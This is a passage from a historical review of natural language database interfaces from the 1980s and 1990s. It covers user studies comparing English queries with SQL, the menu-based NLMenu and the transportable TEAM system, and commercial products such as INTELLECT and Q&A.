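*Natural Language for Database Queries* (Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues, 1983) reviews several studies of people who, unlike Tennant's students, had work of their own to do. Damerau published operating statistics for TQA, the Transformational Question Answering system, which a city planning department used for twelve months. The staff entered 788 queries, about 15 a week, and completed 513 (65%) of them successfully. Vassiliou and colleagues point out that Damerau gave no information about the users' training, the help they received or how the queries were scored. A query that returned the wrong figure may therefore have counted as completed.

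The scoring method can change a result considerably. Tennant's thesis counts every inappropriate response as an error by PLANES, even when the question was badly put, because there was no reliable way to measure how clear a question was. Vassiliou and colleagues, citing an earlier report by Tennant on what appear to be the same 402 questions, attribute only 40 of the 117 errors to PLANES. Leaving out the other 77 questions would raise PLANES's success rate from 68% to 85%.

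Krause studied the German version of User Specialty Languages (USL), an IBM system, and reported that more than 80% of queries succeeded, a higher rate than TQA's. But all 2,200 requests in the study came from one person, whom Tennant describes as an expert user. Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983) note in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* that Krause also allowed changes to the system's vocabulary during the study. The result is good evidence that a practised user with a well-maintained vocabulary could make USL work, but weak evidence about occasional users, whom USL's developers did not intend to serve.

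### English and SQL on paper

None of these studies compared using English with learning a query language. Two groups at New York University, with some members in common, made that comparison with the English version of USL. USL suited the purpose because it translated questions into SQL, so people could use either language on the same database. Its designers had also decided against the clarifying dialogues of systems like RENDEZVOUS, so the program had to interpret each question without the user's help.

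For the laboratory study, Vassiliou and colleagues recruited 61 students with little or no experience of computing. All spent two hours learning about the subject, donations by the university's alumni. Then 34 students had three and a half hours of training in USL's English, 17 had the same amount in SQL, and the other ten had only a ten-minute introduction to USL. Everyone then wrote queries on paper for 15 questions, and two examiners graded them.

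The trained groups did about equally well. The examiners judged 44.6% of the English queries and 53.3% of the SQL queries "essentially correct", which allowed for small errors that a good system might have caught. On a ten-point scale of correctness, the average was 6.89 for English and 7.14 for SQL, a difference that was not statistically significant. The English queries were shorter, averaging 21 words against 34 for SQL, and took less time to write.

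The ten students without language training managed only 4.7%. Most of them wrote instructions instead of questions, telling the computer to fetch the identifiers of large donors from one table and match them with names in another. Someone might brief an assistant this way in perfectly good English, but USL had no rules for it. Since the appeal of English was that people already knew it, this may be the most damaging result of the study. The trained students also had to compromise, by using stilted language. One asked where "the alumnus whose first is john and whose last name is eastburn" lives, when "Where does John Eastburn live?" would have been enough.

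English had no clear advantage in other comparisons either. Small and Weldon tested novices with a simulated language processor and found that they formulated queries faster in SQL, the opposite of the New York result. Because the processor was simulated, parser faults are unlikely to explain the difference. Shneiderman gave people brief training in SQL and counted the valid queries they asked in each language. The totals did not differ significantly, but people who started with English made more errors than people who started with SQL. One possible reason is that writing SQL first taught people what the database could answer.

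### Eight advisers and the alumni records

The field study by Jarke and colleagues tested the same two languages in an office at New York University's business school. The database held records of about 25,000 graduates and donors, including their education and gifts. Deans and fund-raisers were supposed to query it themselves, but they lacked the time and patience for a research project, so the researchers paid eight young people to act as advisers. Each adviser would meet an official, write down a request, work on it at a terminal and bring back the answer.

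The advisers were four women and four men with an average age of 24 and a little experience of computing. Four started with USL and four with SQL, and they swapped after about six weeks so that the researchers could compare each person's results in both languages. They had training in each language before they used it. Over the two phases, the advisers received 39 different requests and tackled 28 of them in both languages. Jarke and colleagues counted each adviser's work on a request as a task, for a total of 87 tasks and 1,081 queries.

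One of the simpler requests was for a list of alumni in California whose surnames begin with S. The model answer in English asked for those "whose last name is like S%", which uses the percent sign, SQL's symbol for any further letters, even though USL was supposed to replace SQL.

| Measure | USL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks essentially correct, both phases | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Tasks essentially correct, first phase | 4.8% | 39.1% |
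| Tasks essentially correct, second phase | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Queries per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Words and symbols per query | 10.6 | 34.2 |
| Minutes per task | 120 | 108 |
| Queries with essentially correct output | 3.8% | 13.8% |

SQL also did better on the 28 requests that advisers had tackled in both languages. It gave the better result on 17, English did on five, and the other six were equal. The five where English did better had little in common except that an adviser could usually split them into several easy, independent questions.

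English queries were about a third as long as SQL queries and took advisers 7.7 minutes each to produce, compared with 10.8 for SQL. But advisers needed about 50% more queries in English, so a task took slightly longer. Advisers did poorly with both languages. With SQL, an adviser spent nearly two hours on a task and failed to complete it correctly more than half the time. Jarke and colleagues found it hard to imagine executives tolerating either language.

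The advisers also failed in different ways with the two languages. In SQL, they were most often held up by their own mistakes, such as typing errors or badly formed queries. They could find the mistake in the rejected query and try again. USL gave almost no indication of which part of a question it had failed on, so advisers could only try other words. After a failed query, they rephrased 37% of the time in English and 20% in SQL, where they were more likely to attempt the same query again. Finding wording that USL would accept often became a goal in itself and distracted advisers from the official's request. When asked why a session had failed, they said they couldn't figure out how to do it in 52% of English sessions and 20% of SQL sessions.

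### How much of the gap came from the prototype

USL was a prototype, and its faults affected the first phase most. The researchers did not fix several bugs until that phase was nearly over, and they considered the second phase a fairer comparison. But the improvement from 4.8% to 30% was from only one correct task out of 21 to six out of 20. With SQL, ten out of 20 were correct in the second phase. Three of the eight advisers produced all the successes in English, and one of them produced more than half.

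The swap also makes the phases harder to compare. The people who used English in the second phase had already spent six weeks using SQL on the same database, and the requests had become somewhat easier. Their better results could have come from repairs to the program, practice with the data or the easier requests, and groups of four people are too small to separate these causes.

For both languages, the advisers worked on printing terminals over noisy telephone lines at 300 baud, or about 30 characters a second. When Jarke and colleagues removed the queries that the lines had spoiled, results improved in both languages but the gap remained. In the second phase, 10.1% of the remaining English queries produced at least partly correct output, compared with 28.4% in SQL. USL also lacked some features, such as sorting, and a quarter of the English tasks could not be completed in full. The gap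 remained even on the fully solvable tasks, where the success rates were 23.6% in English and 52.4% in SQL.

The fixed vocabulary is a stronger objection. Jarke and colleagues attributed 18% of the failed English queries to gaps in the system's subject-specific part, such as missing words, and they left that part unchanged throughout. Krause's higher success rate suggests that months of adaptation would have helped. A single unknown word can make a whole question fail, so a small vocabulary is riskier than the laboratory study had seemed to show. In that study, Vassiliou and colleagues found that subject-specific words the students had used only once or twice made up just 6.2% of all occurrences of subject-specific words, and they concluded that a designer could leave these rare words out without serious loss. But an average question contained about nine subject-specific words. If each independently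 had a 6.2% chance of being missing from the vocabulary, 44% of questions would contain at least one missing word. Many of the rare words were synonyms of common ones, so users could have recovered by rewording, but only if the system had told them which word to change.

The effect of moving from paper to a terminal is clearest among the advisers, who had taken a written test before the field study began. The researchers graded the queries in all three settings on the same scale.

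| Queries essentially correct | USL | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| The eight advisers, on paper | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| The students in the laboratory study, on paper | 44.6% | 53.3% |
| The eight advisers, in the field | 22.3% | 45.6% |

The advisers did slightly better in English than in SQL in the written tests. In the field, their success rate fell by about a third in SQL and by more than two thirds in English. Real requests were more complex than test questions, and a single difficult request could lead to many failed attempts. The graders judged that a good system could have handled or helped to correct 75.5% of the English queries from the field, compared with 57% of the SQL queries. The English figure depends on a hypothetical system, but it suggests that the advisers generally expressed themselves well enough for a person to see what they wanted.

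The field study is therefore strong evidence that this version of USL was worse than SQL for these eight people, but much weaker evidence about English interfaces in general. Jarke and colleagues took the same view and did not reject the approach, noting that most of the more ambitious systems were not yet ready for such a test. Still, they had found no advantage for English in correct queries or completed tasks, and they observed that Krause had found none in later work either.

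### Preference, choice and success

At the end of the second phase, all eight advisers preferred SQL, mainly because it was predictable. A small change to a working English question might make it fail, and when it did, they could not tell why or what to do next. They preferred SQL even though they described complex queries in it as difficult and prone to error, and often found such queries easier to write in English.

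Several weeks later, five of the eight returned and chose a language for each of six new tasks. The researchers had modelled two of the tasks on earlier requests where English had clearly done better, two on requests where SQL had, and two on requests where the languages had been equal. The advisers chose SQL for 26 of the 30 attempts, including eight of the ten on the tasks that suited English. Their preference for SQL may have been slightly weaker than these figures suggest, because twice an adviser tried to switch from SQL to English and could not get the computer to do it.

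The advisers' choices matched their stated preference, but neither measures how well English worked on a given task. An adviser who picked SQL for a task that suited English may have been avoiding an unpredictable program, or may have remembered that SQL had worked more often overall. Ratings from individual sessions partly support the second explanation. Advisers rated SQL's suitability 3.3 out of 5 on average and English's 2.3, and the ratings closely followed how well the session had gone. SQL and English sessions with the same middling rating also had similar results. Because SQL was both more predictable and more successful, the study cannot show how much each quality contributed to the advisers' trust. Separating the two would require an English interface that succeeded as often as SQL but had limits as hard to foresee as this one's.

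The advisers judged their own results with USL fairly realistically, erring on the low side rather than trusting the system too much. By the researchers' assessment, 26.6% of English sessions were at least partly successful, but the advisers reported success in only 17.3%. Tennant's students also usually knew when they had failed. Both groups were using programs that often went wrong, which gave them good reason to check the results. Their caution is a poor guide to how people would treat an interface that usually worked and whose occasional errors looked like correct answers.

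Jarke and colleagues noticed that once users found that a feature of USL did not work, they rarely tried it again, even after the researchers had fixed it.

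## Menus that show the limits, and grammars that move, 1981 to 1987

Tennant's tests of PLANES had shown that users could not work out which questions the program would accept. By 1983 Tennant was at Texas Instruments, where he helped build NLMenu, a system that replaced typing with menus of words the program could handle. Other researchers were more concerned about the work each new interface required. Moerdler reports that moving LIFER, the tool behind LADDER, to a new subject took a skilled designer several weeks. At SRI, where LADDER came from, Barbara Grosz and colleagues built TEAM. Its users could still type freely, and someone who knew the data could adapt it to a new database by answering its questions.

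### Questions built from menus

In *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding*, Tennant, Ross and colleagues wanted users to expect exactly what the program could do. A program could not be made to accept practically any question, and occasional users would forget their training. Builders usually collected failed questions and extended the grammar to cover them. In *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, Thompson, Ross and colleagues objected that this often leaves coverage spotty, because a question very similar to one that works may still fail, and users cannot generalise from the ones that work.

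NLMenu displayed its menus in the upper half of the screen and the sentence so far in the lower half. The user picked a word or phrase with a mouse, and the program highlighted the items that could legally come next. The other menus were inactive but stayed visible, so the user could still see the rest of the vocabulary. A typical request began "Find the average weight of parts whose part color is red or blue". When the sentence needed a value, such as a colour, the program could open a list of values from the database or a window for typing one in. A "rubout" command removed the latest choice.

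To fill the menus, the program had to determine which items could follow an unfinished sentence. NLMenu parsed each item as the user chose it, while most parsers of the time started only when the sentence was complete. The toy grammar below, for the university database, shows how this worked. Words in capitals are types of phrase, words in quotation marks are menu items, and words in angle brackets are values from the database.

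```
1  QUERY     →  "Find" THINGS
2  THINGS    →  STUDENTS
3  THINGS    →  COURSES
4  STUDENTS  →  "students who take" COURSES
5  COURSES   →  "courses" "taught by" <lecturer>
6  COURSES   →  "courses" "that require" <course>
```

The program first works out what each type of phrase can begin with. No rule says directly that THINGS can begin with the word "courses", but THINGS can begin with COURSES, and COURSES begins with "courses". A reachability matrix records all such links, direct and indirect. Let M be a matrix with a 1 wherever a rule for the phrase in that row begins with the item in that column, and a 0 everywhere else. M² then marks the links that take two steps, M³ those that take three, and the full matrix is

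R = M ∨ M² ∨ M³ ∨ …

where ∨ means "or" and the series stops when another step adds nothing. In the toy grammar, two steps are enough.

The parser is called a left-corner parser because it starts from a rule's left corner, the first item on the rule's right-hand side. When the user picks an item, the parser finds the rules whose right-hand sides begin with that item and that could help build the required phrase. It then records what must come next in each rule.

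1. A QUERY can begin only with "Find", so that is the only active item, and the user picks it. Rule 1 now needs THINGS. According to the matrix, THINGS can begin with "students who take" or "courses", so the program highlights those two.
2. The user picks "courses", which is the left corner of rules 5 and 6. Both build COURSES, and THINGS can begin with COURSES, so the parser keeps both possibilities open. Rule 5 needs "taught by" and rule 6 needs "that require", so the next menu offers both.
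3. The user picks "taught by", which eliminates rule 6. Rule 5 now needs a lecturer, and the program opens a list of names.

When the user picks Jones, rule 5 is complete and the parser has a COURSES phrase. Rule 3 turns it into THINGS, which completes rule 1, and the sentence is "Find courses taught by Jones". In the real system, each menu item also carried a fragment of the database query, and each rule specified how to combine the fragments, so completing the sentence also completed the query.

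With this grammar, a user cannot ask which courses Smith takes, although the TAKES table holds the answer. The user can see this limit in the menus, because no item leads to a student's name.

### The 0% failure rate

Tennant and colleagues claimed a "0% failure rate" for NLMenu. In one sense this is true by construction, because the menus offer only items that can continue a legal sentence, so every finished sentence has a parse and a query. But the figure covers only finished sentences, so it leaves out anyone who searches the menus, finds no way to ask the question and gives up. Users waste less time on rewording because they meet the program's limits before they finish a question, but the menus do not increase the number of questions the program can answer.

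The guarantee also does not cover meaning. NLMenu's grammar allowed ambiguous sentences, although Thompson and Ross wrote in their patent on the system, *Natural-language interface generating system*, that users' commands "cannot be misunderstood by the database system". One example is a request for courses that are prerequisites of Computer Science courses "and whose course credits is 3". The three credits could belong to the prerequisites or to the courses that require them. NLMenu detected such ambiguities and displayed the readings with different indentation so that the user could choose. Unlike RENDEZVOUS, it did this only when it found more than one reading. Thompson and colleagues thought people had trouble comparing a restatement with their original question.

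The designers chose a single reading in advance for sentences that mixed "and" with "or". As in many programming languages, "and" binds more tightly than "or" unless the user adds parentheses. A user who wants parts from Paris or London that weigh more than 15 might build a request for parts "whose part city is Paris or whose part city is London and whose part weight is greater than 15". Under this convention, the weight limit applies only to London. In the sample data that Thompson and colleagues print, Paris has two parts, weighing 17 and 12, and neither of the London parts weighs more than 14. The program would return both Paris parts, when the user wanted only the heavier one. This is a silent error, because the sentence is legal, the query runs and the result looks reasonable. Thompson and colleagues report that an experiment showed people could easily learn the convention, but they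 give no figures.

A legal sentence with the wrong meaning could do more harm when it changed the data than when it only retrieved it. One of their sample commands begins "Delete parts whose part status is". The owner of an interface could at least leave deletion out of its menus.

The same program could also run with a grammar of SQL instead of English. It then prevented every syntax error, but it did not necessarily stop a user from combining a table with another table's column. Whether a legal sentence made sense therefore depended on how much information about the data the grammar contained.

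### The pilot studies

Tennant and colleagues ran a series of pilot studies similar to the PLANES tests. All the participants, both experienced computer users and novices, solved all their problems, whereas the PLANES students had averaged five out of seven. Participants said that the wording was not always what they would have chosen, but that they had no difficulty finding it. When they were unsure which item to pick, they looked through the inactive menus for hints. Because they could erase a choice without penalty, they were willing to explore.

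Tennant and colleagues do not say how many people took part, what problems they were given, how long they took or how many wrong queries they ran along the way. A perfect score could mean that the menus worked very well or that the problems were easy. The database was a three-table textbook example about suppliers and parts, far simpler than the Navy records behind PLANES.

Thompson and Ross describe what appear to be the same experiments. Two of NLMenu's developers ran them, using a grammar that a third had written by hand for this database. One important finding concerned requests for columns from more than one table, such as a list of parts with their suppliers' names. NLMenu did not yet fully support these requests when the developers applied for the patent. A question can therefore be impossible to express even when the database has the data and the menus include both subjects.

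The studies are reasonable evidence that novices could use the menus on a small database without the repeated rewording seen with PLANES. They provide little evidence about how often people with their own questions would find what they needed.

### Menus generated from a schema

NLMenu was also easy to move to a new database. The database's owner answered a series of menu-based questions about which tables to include, which columns held numbers, which columns identified a row and which joins to allow. The owner also supplied phrases for the joins, such as "who play for" to link pitchers to teams. Thompson and colleagues write that this took minutes and required only an elementary knowledge of tables, keys and joins.

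The program inserted the answers into a general grammar of about 25 rules. One of its templates, in simplified notation, was

```
<table>-MOD  →  "whose <table> <column> is" <value>
```

In the suppliers and parts database, the owner listed four non-numeric columns for parts, three for suppliers and two for shipments, so the template produced nine rules. The first began "whose part city is". The complete grammar for the three tables had 72 rules and 84 dictionary entries.

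The general grammar could be this small because it needed only one wording for each query, and users only had to recognise that wording on the screen. The wording could be stilted, as in "whose course department is", but the owner could edit the phrases. Generating the rules mechanically also kept the designer from forgetting a column. Thompson and Ross cite a similar experience at SRI, where Kurt Konolige generated grammar rules from other rules and exposed gaps in a grammar that had taken five years to develop by hand.

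Thompson and colleagues called a generated interface "provably correct" if the general grammar was correct and the owner's answers were valid. The answers were valid only if, for example, the tables and columns existed and each join connected columns of comparable types. But until recently, SQL systems had distinguished only text from numbers, so the check would have accepted a join between a part's weight and a supplier's status rating, which would produce meaningless matches. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledged that only tests with people, not a proof, could show that the language was natural.

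The menus became harder to use as the schema grew. Each choice narrowed the next, which kept the growth manageable at first. Tennant and colleagues estimated that in an interface with a hundred modifying phrases and five types of noun, only about twenty of the phrases would make sense after any one noun. They had built about ten interfaces, some of them reasonably large, without trouble. But Thompson and colleagues wrote that people began to have difficulty finding the right item when there were more than about ten tables, or more than about twenty columns in one table. PLANES, with its forty record formats, was well beyond that. Moerdler also concluded that the menus would become too large with big databases, and did not consider NLMenu a true natural language interface.

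An owner could split a large database among several interfaces, each covering a few related tables. But this would again partly hide the limits, because users would have to know which interface to open and could not ask a question that needed tables from two interfaces unless someone merged them.

### TEAM and the database expert

TEAM grew out of an earlier SRI prototype. In *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, Hendrix and Lewis (1981) proposed acquiring a new database's structure and vocabulary through simple dialogues with someone who knew the data but not the technology. In *Transportability and Generality In A Natural-Language Interface System*, Martin, Appelt and Pereira (1983) called a system transportable if an expert in the subject, rather than in linguistics or artificial intelligence, could move it to a new database.

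This required TEAM to keep its knowledge of English separate from its knowledge of the database, which LADDER's grammar had combined. TEAM used a general grammar to translate a question into a logical form, a formal expression of its literal meaning. A separate component then used information about the tables to turn the logical form into a query. SRI's specialists wrote the grammar, the parser, the rules for producing logical forms and a basic vocabulary by hand, but only had to do so once.

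The database expert supplied the rest by filling in menus about tables, columns and words. The expert needed to know what a verb or a plural was, but not much more about grammar. Verbs took the most work. Moerdler describes how TEAM learned "cover" for a database of countries and their areas, and Copestake and Sparck Jones add the last of these steps:

1. TEAM suggests the forms "covers", "covered" and "covered", and the expert accepts them.
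2. TEAM asks for a sentence that uses the verb in the most general way, and the expert enters "A country covers an area". TEAM concludes that the verb takes an object. It creates a relation, cover(country, area), with the subject in the first place and the object in the second.
3. TEAM asks whether "An area is covered" means the same as "Something covers an area". The expert's answer tells it how the verb behaves in the passive.

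TEAM can now relate a question such as "What area does Peru cover?" to the column of areas. Its general grammar handles other forms of the question without further help, whereas a LADDER template would have covered only one form.

This procedure is hard to extend to verbs that take a whole clause, such as "require" in "Which courses require students to take Basic Maths?" TEAM's designers argued in 1987 that database users would not need such verbs, a view Copestake and Sparck Jones considered over-optimistic. The questions also followed the structure of the database, which does not always match the way people think about its subject. One of TEAM's databases had a column that recorded only whether a ship had a doctor on board. Someone who asks "Who is the doctor on the Vincennes?" thinks of a doctor as a person with a name. An interface needs some such notion to explain what information is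 missing, and it cannot get one from a yes/no column.

There was little published evidence that TEAM worked. Moerdler considered it perhaps the most successful system at moving between databases, but cited only informal testing. Thompson and Ross complained that Grosz had described neither the people who had set up interfaces with TEAM nor how usable the results were. Thompson and Ross were promoting a rival system, and their own evidence for generated menus was that visitors to their demonstrations could use them. Neither group had published anything like the field study of USL.

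### Portability against coverage

NLMenu's users could not use their own wording, but they could see what the program covered and when a phrase was missing. TEAM let users type questions in their own words without showing them its limits, which now depended partly on what the database expert had remembered to enter. If the expert had left out "cover", a user could not tell whether the word, the grammar or the data was missing.

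In 1990 Copestake and Sparck Jones wrote that there would be "a tradeoff between portability and coverage". Kaplan's CO-OP is a clear example. Thompson and Ross report that moving it to a new database took five hours, though it still took an expert. They also report that its grammar accepted only questions beginning with words like "who" and "what". A designer who works on one database for months can add the verbs, synonyms and indirect relationships that its users need. But Copestake and Sparck Jones warned that an interface full of such database-specific shortcuts would probably fail when people used the database in ways its designers had not foreseen, or when the database changed.

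They recommended a model of the subject, separate from both the grammar and the tables, that would describe things like doctors and teaching as people understand them. This should improve coverage without tying the grammar to one database, but someone has to build a model for each subject, which is harder than answering questions about columns. Ayuso, Shaked and Weischedel, at the research company BBN, accepted some of this extra work. Their tool for teaching an interface about a new subject was in use at the Naval Ocean Systems Center and was designed for a trained person, though not an expert in artificial intelligence. Copestake and Sparck Jones thought that fitting a flexible interface to a complex database would almost certainly take longer than learning the query language and require at least as much skill.

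## Commercial products and why the field stalled, 1981 to 2002

In 1985, the market research firm Ovum forecast that a natural language interface would be a standard option for database users by 1987. Another firm, INPUT, forecast the same year in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* that yearly spending on such systems would grow from $40 million in 1985 to $200 million in 1990. In 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues quoted Ovum's forecast and wrote that people still treated these interfaces as research or exotic systems, although several were on sale.

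INPUT's starting figure looks high. INPUT estimated that the market leader, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, had 40% of the 1984 market and had taken in about $4 million in the year to March 1984. That would make the whole market roughly $10 million, although the two periods don't match exactly.

### INTELLECT

Larry Harris founded the Artificial Intelligence Corporation in 1975. His prototype, ROBOT, became INTELLECT, which went on sale for mainframes in 1981. By 1985 it cost $69,500 with training and support, and INPUT counted more than 260 installations, mostly at very large companies. At Du Pont, over 100 employees used it to ask about the production and sales of plastics and resins.

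In *ROBOT*, Harris (1977) described a program that used the database itself as its main source of knowledge, so connecting it to another database took little effort. Given "California salesmen", one of Harris's examples, a program of this kind can find "California" in a column of states and "salesmen" in a column of jobs, then search for rows that contain both. Some words appear in more than one column. "New York" could be a city or a state, so INTELLECT asked the user to choose.

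Each customer also needed a lexicon that linked the company's own terms and synonyms to columns and calculations. According to EDP Analyzer's *Query Systems for End Users* (1982), the vendor usually took about 15 working days to produce one. The vendor charged extra for this work but also trained customers to do it themselves.

Filene's, a chain of department stores in Boston, began with a lexicon for six employees who administered staff benefits. On the first day, the personnel department's backlog of requests for a programmer fell from 34 to 20. The six users soon entered almost all the department's queries themselves. Filene's then prepared a sales and inventory system for hundreds of employees and found their wording much harder to anticipate. The early success probably owed much to the small group's shared vocabulary.

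Copestake and Sparck Jones thought that INTELLECT's heavy dependence on the database made its language inflexible. They illustrate the general problem with the question "Is there a lecturer named Tomlinson or Thompson?" If the department employs neither, the right answer is no, but a program that recognises names only by finding them in the data cannot interpret the question.

When INTELLECT could not interpret part of a question, it displayed that part and asked the user to clarify it. Users could therefore see which word to change, as they rarely could with USL. The display helped less when INTELLECT recognized every word but could not perform the task. Crout (1981), who worked for the vendor, wrote that added features such as arithmetic and sorting made INTELLECT more useful but made its range harder to describe to newcomers, who could not tell which kinds of summary it could produce and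 which required more complex processing.

Crout also wrote that INTELLECT required no training, but EDP Analyzer reports that the vendor spent about an hour with new users, explaining what the database covered and letting them practise. Crout reported a high success rate on several hundred queries from two customers. This evidence comes from the vendor, and people who stopped using the program would have contributed few queries.

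The vendor later merged with another company to form Trinzic, which was still selling INTELLECT in 1995.

### Q&A and the buyers who ignored its English

Gary Hendrix, who had written LIFER and worked on LADDER, wanted to build something similar for the Apple computer. In *Bringing Natural Language Processing to the Microcomputer Market*, Hendrix (1986) recalls that LADDER's code was more than 100 times too large for the Apple's memory. The idea eventually led to Q&A, which his company Symantec launched for the IBM PC in September 1985. It cost $299 and combined a file manager, a report generator, a word processor and a spelling checker with an "intelligent assistant" that accepted questions and commands in English. Within a year it was third on a large distributor's list of best-selling software.

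The assistant drew most of its vocabulary for a new database from the data. Users could add words through a set of lessons called TEACH, but they could not change the grammar. Customisation was therefore the buyer's job, and the resulting language followed the database very closely. Before acting on a request, the assistant displayed its proposed action in English. Hendrix (1986) called this feedback essential in *Q&A*. It protected buyers of a cheap program in much the same way as the confirmation step in Codd's RENDEZVOUS.

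Copestake and Sparck Jones thought that Q&A sold well at least partly because its other features compared well with the competition, and noted that many users did not adopt the English interface. This is compatible with Hendrix's informal polls, in which about half of active users said they used the assistant regularly. At least 10% of the customers polled avoided the assistant because they found the TEACH lessons intimidating. Sales of Q&A are therefore poor evidence of demand for English interfaces. Still, Hendrix reported that many experienced users chose the assistant over the form-based queries in the same package.

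Hendrix was surprised that users were often content with any wording that worked, even one they wouldn't naturally have chosen. He judged their tolerance partly by calls to Symantec's support line, but people who had given up on English and switched to forms had little reason to call. Popular uses included customer lists, expenses and church records. Someone who had typed in such records would know what they contained, so they would be less likely than Tennant's students to ask for data the database didn't contain.

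Symantec moved into utility software, and Hendrix left in 1991, according to the Computer History Museum's *Hendrix, Gary oral history* (2004). The IT History Society's *Symantec Q&A* lists 1998 as Q&A's last year of publication.

### Natural Language Inc. and its strange results

Natural Language Inc. sold a more ambitious program, called Natural Language and earlier DataTalker. In 1990 the version for Unix workstations cost at least $5,000, and the tools for adapting it to a database cost at least $10,000 more. The program's language depended less on the layout of the tables than INTELLECT's or Q&A's. It had a built-in dictionary of common words, and the person who set it up added specialist terms. The program translated each question into a logical form before producing a query.

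Copestake and Sparck Jones credited it with much wider coverage than earlier products, but it tried to derive a query from any input whose words were in its vocabulary, and this could produce "some strange results". They give no examples from the product, but they explain how such results can arise. If nobody has defined a direct link between students and lecturers in the university database, a program asked "Who are Smith's lecturers?" can search for an indirect link and list the lecturers of Smith's courses, which is a sensible guess. The same kind of search could connect "Where does Dr Robinson lecture?" to Robinson's home address. They considered such guesses hard to control and recommended them only as a last resort.

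A program could stop at an unknown word, but it would have no reason to stop at a question about missing data that used only familiar words. The same process can produce silent errors as well as strange results. Copestake and Sparck Jones do not report how often either happened.

They also worried about publicity. In 1989 a reviewer in *Unix World* wrote that the program "speaks English better than the average gas-station attendant". People who believed this would have had little reason to check whether it had interpreted their questions correctly.

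### English Wizard and English Query

In 1994 Harris founded a second company, Linguistic Technology Corporation, which sold English Wizard for personal computers. Androutsopoulos and colleagues list it among the products of 1995 but do not describe how customers set it up or what it did with questions it could not handle. The company later traded as EasyAsk, and Progress Software bought it in 2005.

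Microsoft began including English Query with its SQL Server database in the late 1990s. A developer described the database's subject matter as entities and relationships, such as "customers buy products", and linked each one to tables and columns. Users could therefore ask questions in terms that differed from the table layout, to the extent that the developer's model did. When English Query could interpret a question, it returned the SQL and a restatement of the question that the application could show to the user. Otherwise, it returned an error or a request for clarification.

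SQL Server included English Query at no extra charge, but someone still had to build the model. In 2003, researchers used English Query as the commercial comparison for PRECISE, a system designed to be provably correct. Microsoft left English Query out of SQL Server 2005.

### Limits that users could not see

People in the industry knew early on that the limits of these products were hard for users to see. In 1982 EDP Analyzer warned that users would ask questions the application could not answer, and might mistrust it when it failed on questions that seemed simple. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues described hidden limits as a frequent complaint. This explanation of the stall is therefore well documented from the time, and it bears directly on assurance because it concerns whether users can predict what the program will handle.

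The advisers in the New York field study had preferred SQL largely for this reason. But they were using a prototype that failed most of the time, and there is no comparable study of why companies declined to buy INTELLECT or stopped using it. Q&A's users seem to have tolerated its limits fairly well. Hidden limits clearly frustrated people, but it is not known how many sales vendors lost because of them.

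### The cost of a lexicon

In 1985 INPUT observed that teaching an interface a company's vocabulary could take longer than teaching someone an English-like query language, although the effort might be worthwhile for occasional users. Copestake and Sparck Jones reached a similar conclusion about complex databases in 1990.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of users. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, and each INTELLECT user needed about one hour of instruction. The students in the New York laboratory study had three and a half hours of training in SQL. For *n* users, the English interface takes less time to set up and teach if

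120 + *n* < 3.5*n*

which is true for more than 48 users. A longer SQL course would lower this number, and the students' many errors suggest that they needed one. The time spent maintaining the lexicon would raise it, and the calculation leaves out the price of the software. Still, it suggests why INTELLECT could make sense for Du Pont's hundred users and why a similar lexicon would rarely be worthwhile for one person. Q&A reduced the cost by taking its vocabulary from the data, but this tied its language to the database.

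This explanation is also well documented from the time. It is mainly about money and labour, and it relates to assurance only indirectly, because a hastily built lexicon leaves more words undefined.

### Forms and the demand for access

Buyers also had alternatives. In query by example, a user fills in blank copies of the database tables. Suppose that one table lists employees and their departments, and another lists departments and their managers. To find Thompson's manager, the user

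1. writes "Thompson" in the employee column of the first table;
2. writes the same letter, such as X, in the department column of both tables, which joins them;
3. writes "P.", for "print", in the manager column of the second table.

As with NLMenu, users can see what is available and enter only queries that will run, but they can still enter the wrong query.

Copestake and Sparck Jones reported in 1990 that interfaces of this type were much more popular than English ones on small systems. Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought the field stalled probably mainly because forms and graphics had succeeded and English interfaces had inherent problems. Sources from the time document the popularity of forms, but this ranking of causes is a later judgement.

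There is little evidence that people got more correct answers from forms. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, used SQL, a graphical interface and the natural language interface DataTalker. None was best overall, but English seemed to work better for questions that combined many tables and for questions unlike those in the training. English also makes it easy to ask some questions that are awkward on most forms, such as "Which company supplies every department?" The advantage of forms may have come more from easier setup, since software could generate most of a form interface automatically.

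Another explanation is that few organisations wanted untrained people to query their databases. Copestake and Sparck Jones wrote in 1990 that this was not a major priority for many large databases. Five years earlier, INPUT had warned that sales would depend on how highly companies' computing departments prioritised installing the products. But INPUT also called access to company data a key issue for users, and Filene's had 34 requests waiting. Hendrix may have come closest when he wrote that users did not care about natural language interfaces and "only want to get a job done". They wanted answers, which a form or a specialist could also provide. Sources from the period also support this explanation, but it does not concern assurance.

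### Speech, shared tests and ATIS

Research also changed direction. From 1990, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored evaluations on a shared task called the Air Travel Information System (ATIS). Several laboratories built systems that used the same database to answer spoken questions about flights, and evaluators compared their answers with reference answers. This made results comparable for the first time, addressing a serious problem that Petrick had complained about in 1976. But with only one database, a laboratory gained nothing by making its system portable, and much of the work went into recognising speech.

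The idea that ATIS and speech research caused the stall is mostly hindsight. Copestake and Sparck Jones wrote in 1990 that basic research on database interfaces had declined in recent years. They thought this was probably appropriate, because much progress would come from more general work on language and databases. Androutsopoulos and colleagues also noted a drop in the number of papers, but did not attribute it to ATIS. The shift to ATIS and speech research may have slowed the development of later products, but it cannot explain why companies did not buy more of the products already on sale in the 1980s.

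ATIS did address assurance in its scoring, since the early evaluations counted a wrong answer as two errors and a missing answer as one. The two interfaces in the first section are both 80% accurate, but under this rule the one that declines the other 20 questions would get an error score of 20, and the one that answers them wrongly would get 40.

### The progress both reviews saw

The reviews of 1990 and 1995 both reported progress. In 1990, Copestake and Sparck Jones found the commercial situation more interesting than it had been for some time. General-purpose language software had made new interfaces much easier to build, and Natural Language Inc. had shown that techniques from research laboratories could work in a product. In 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues reported that an interface that produced SQL could often be moved to another database system with only minor changes, provided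 the data covered the same subject.

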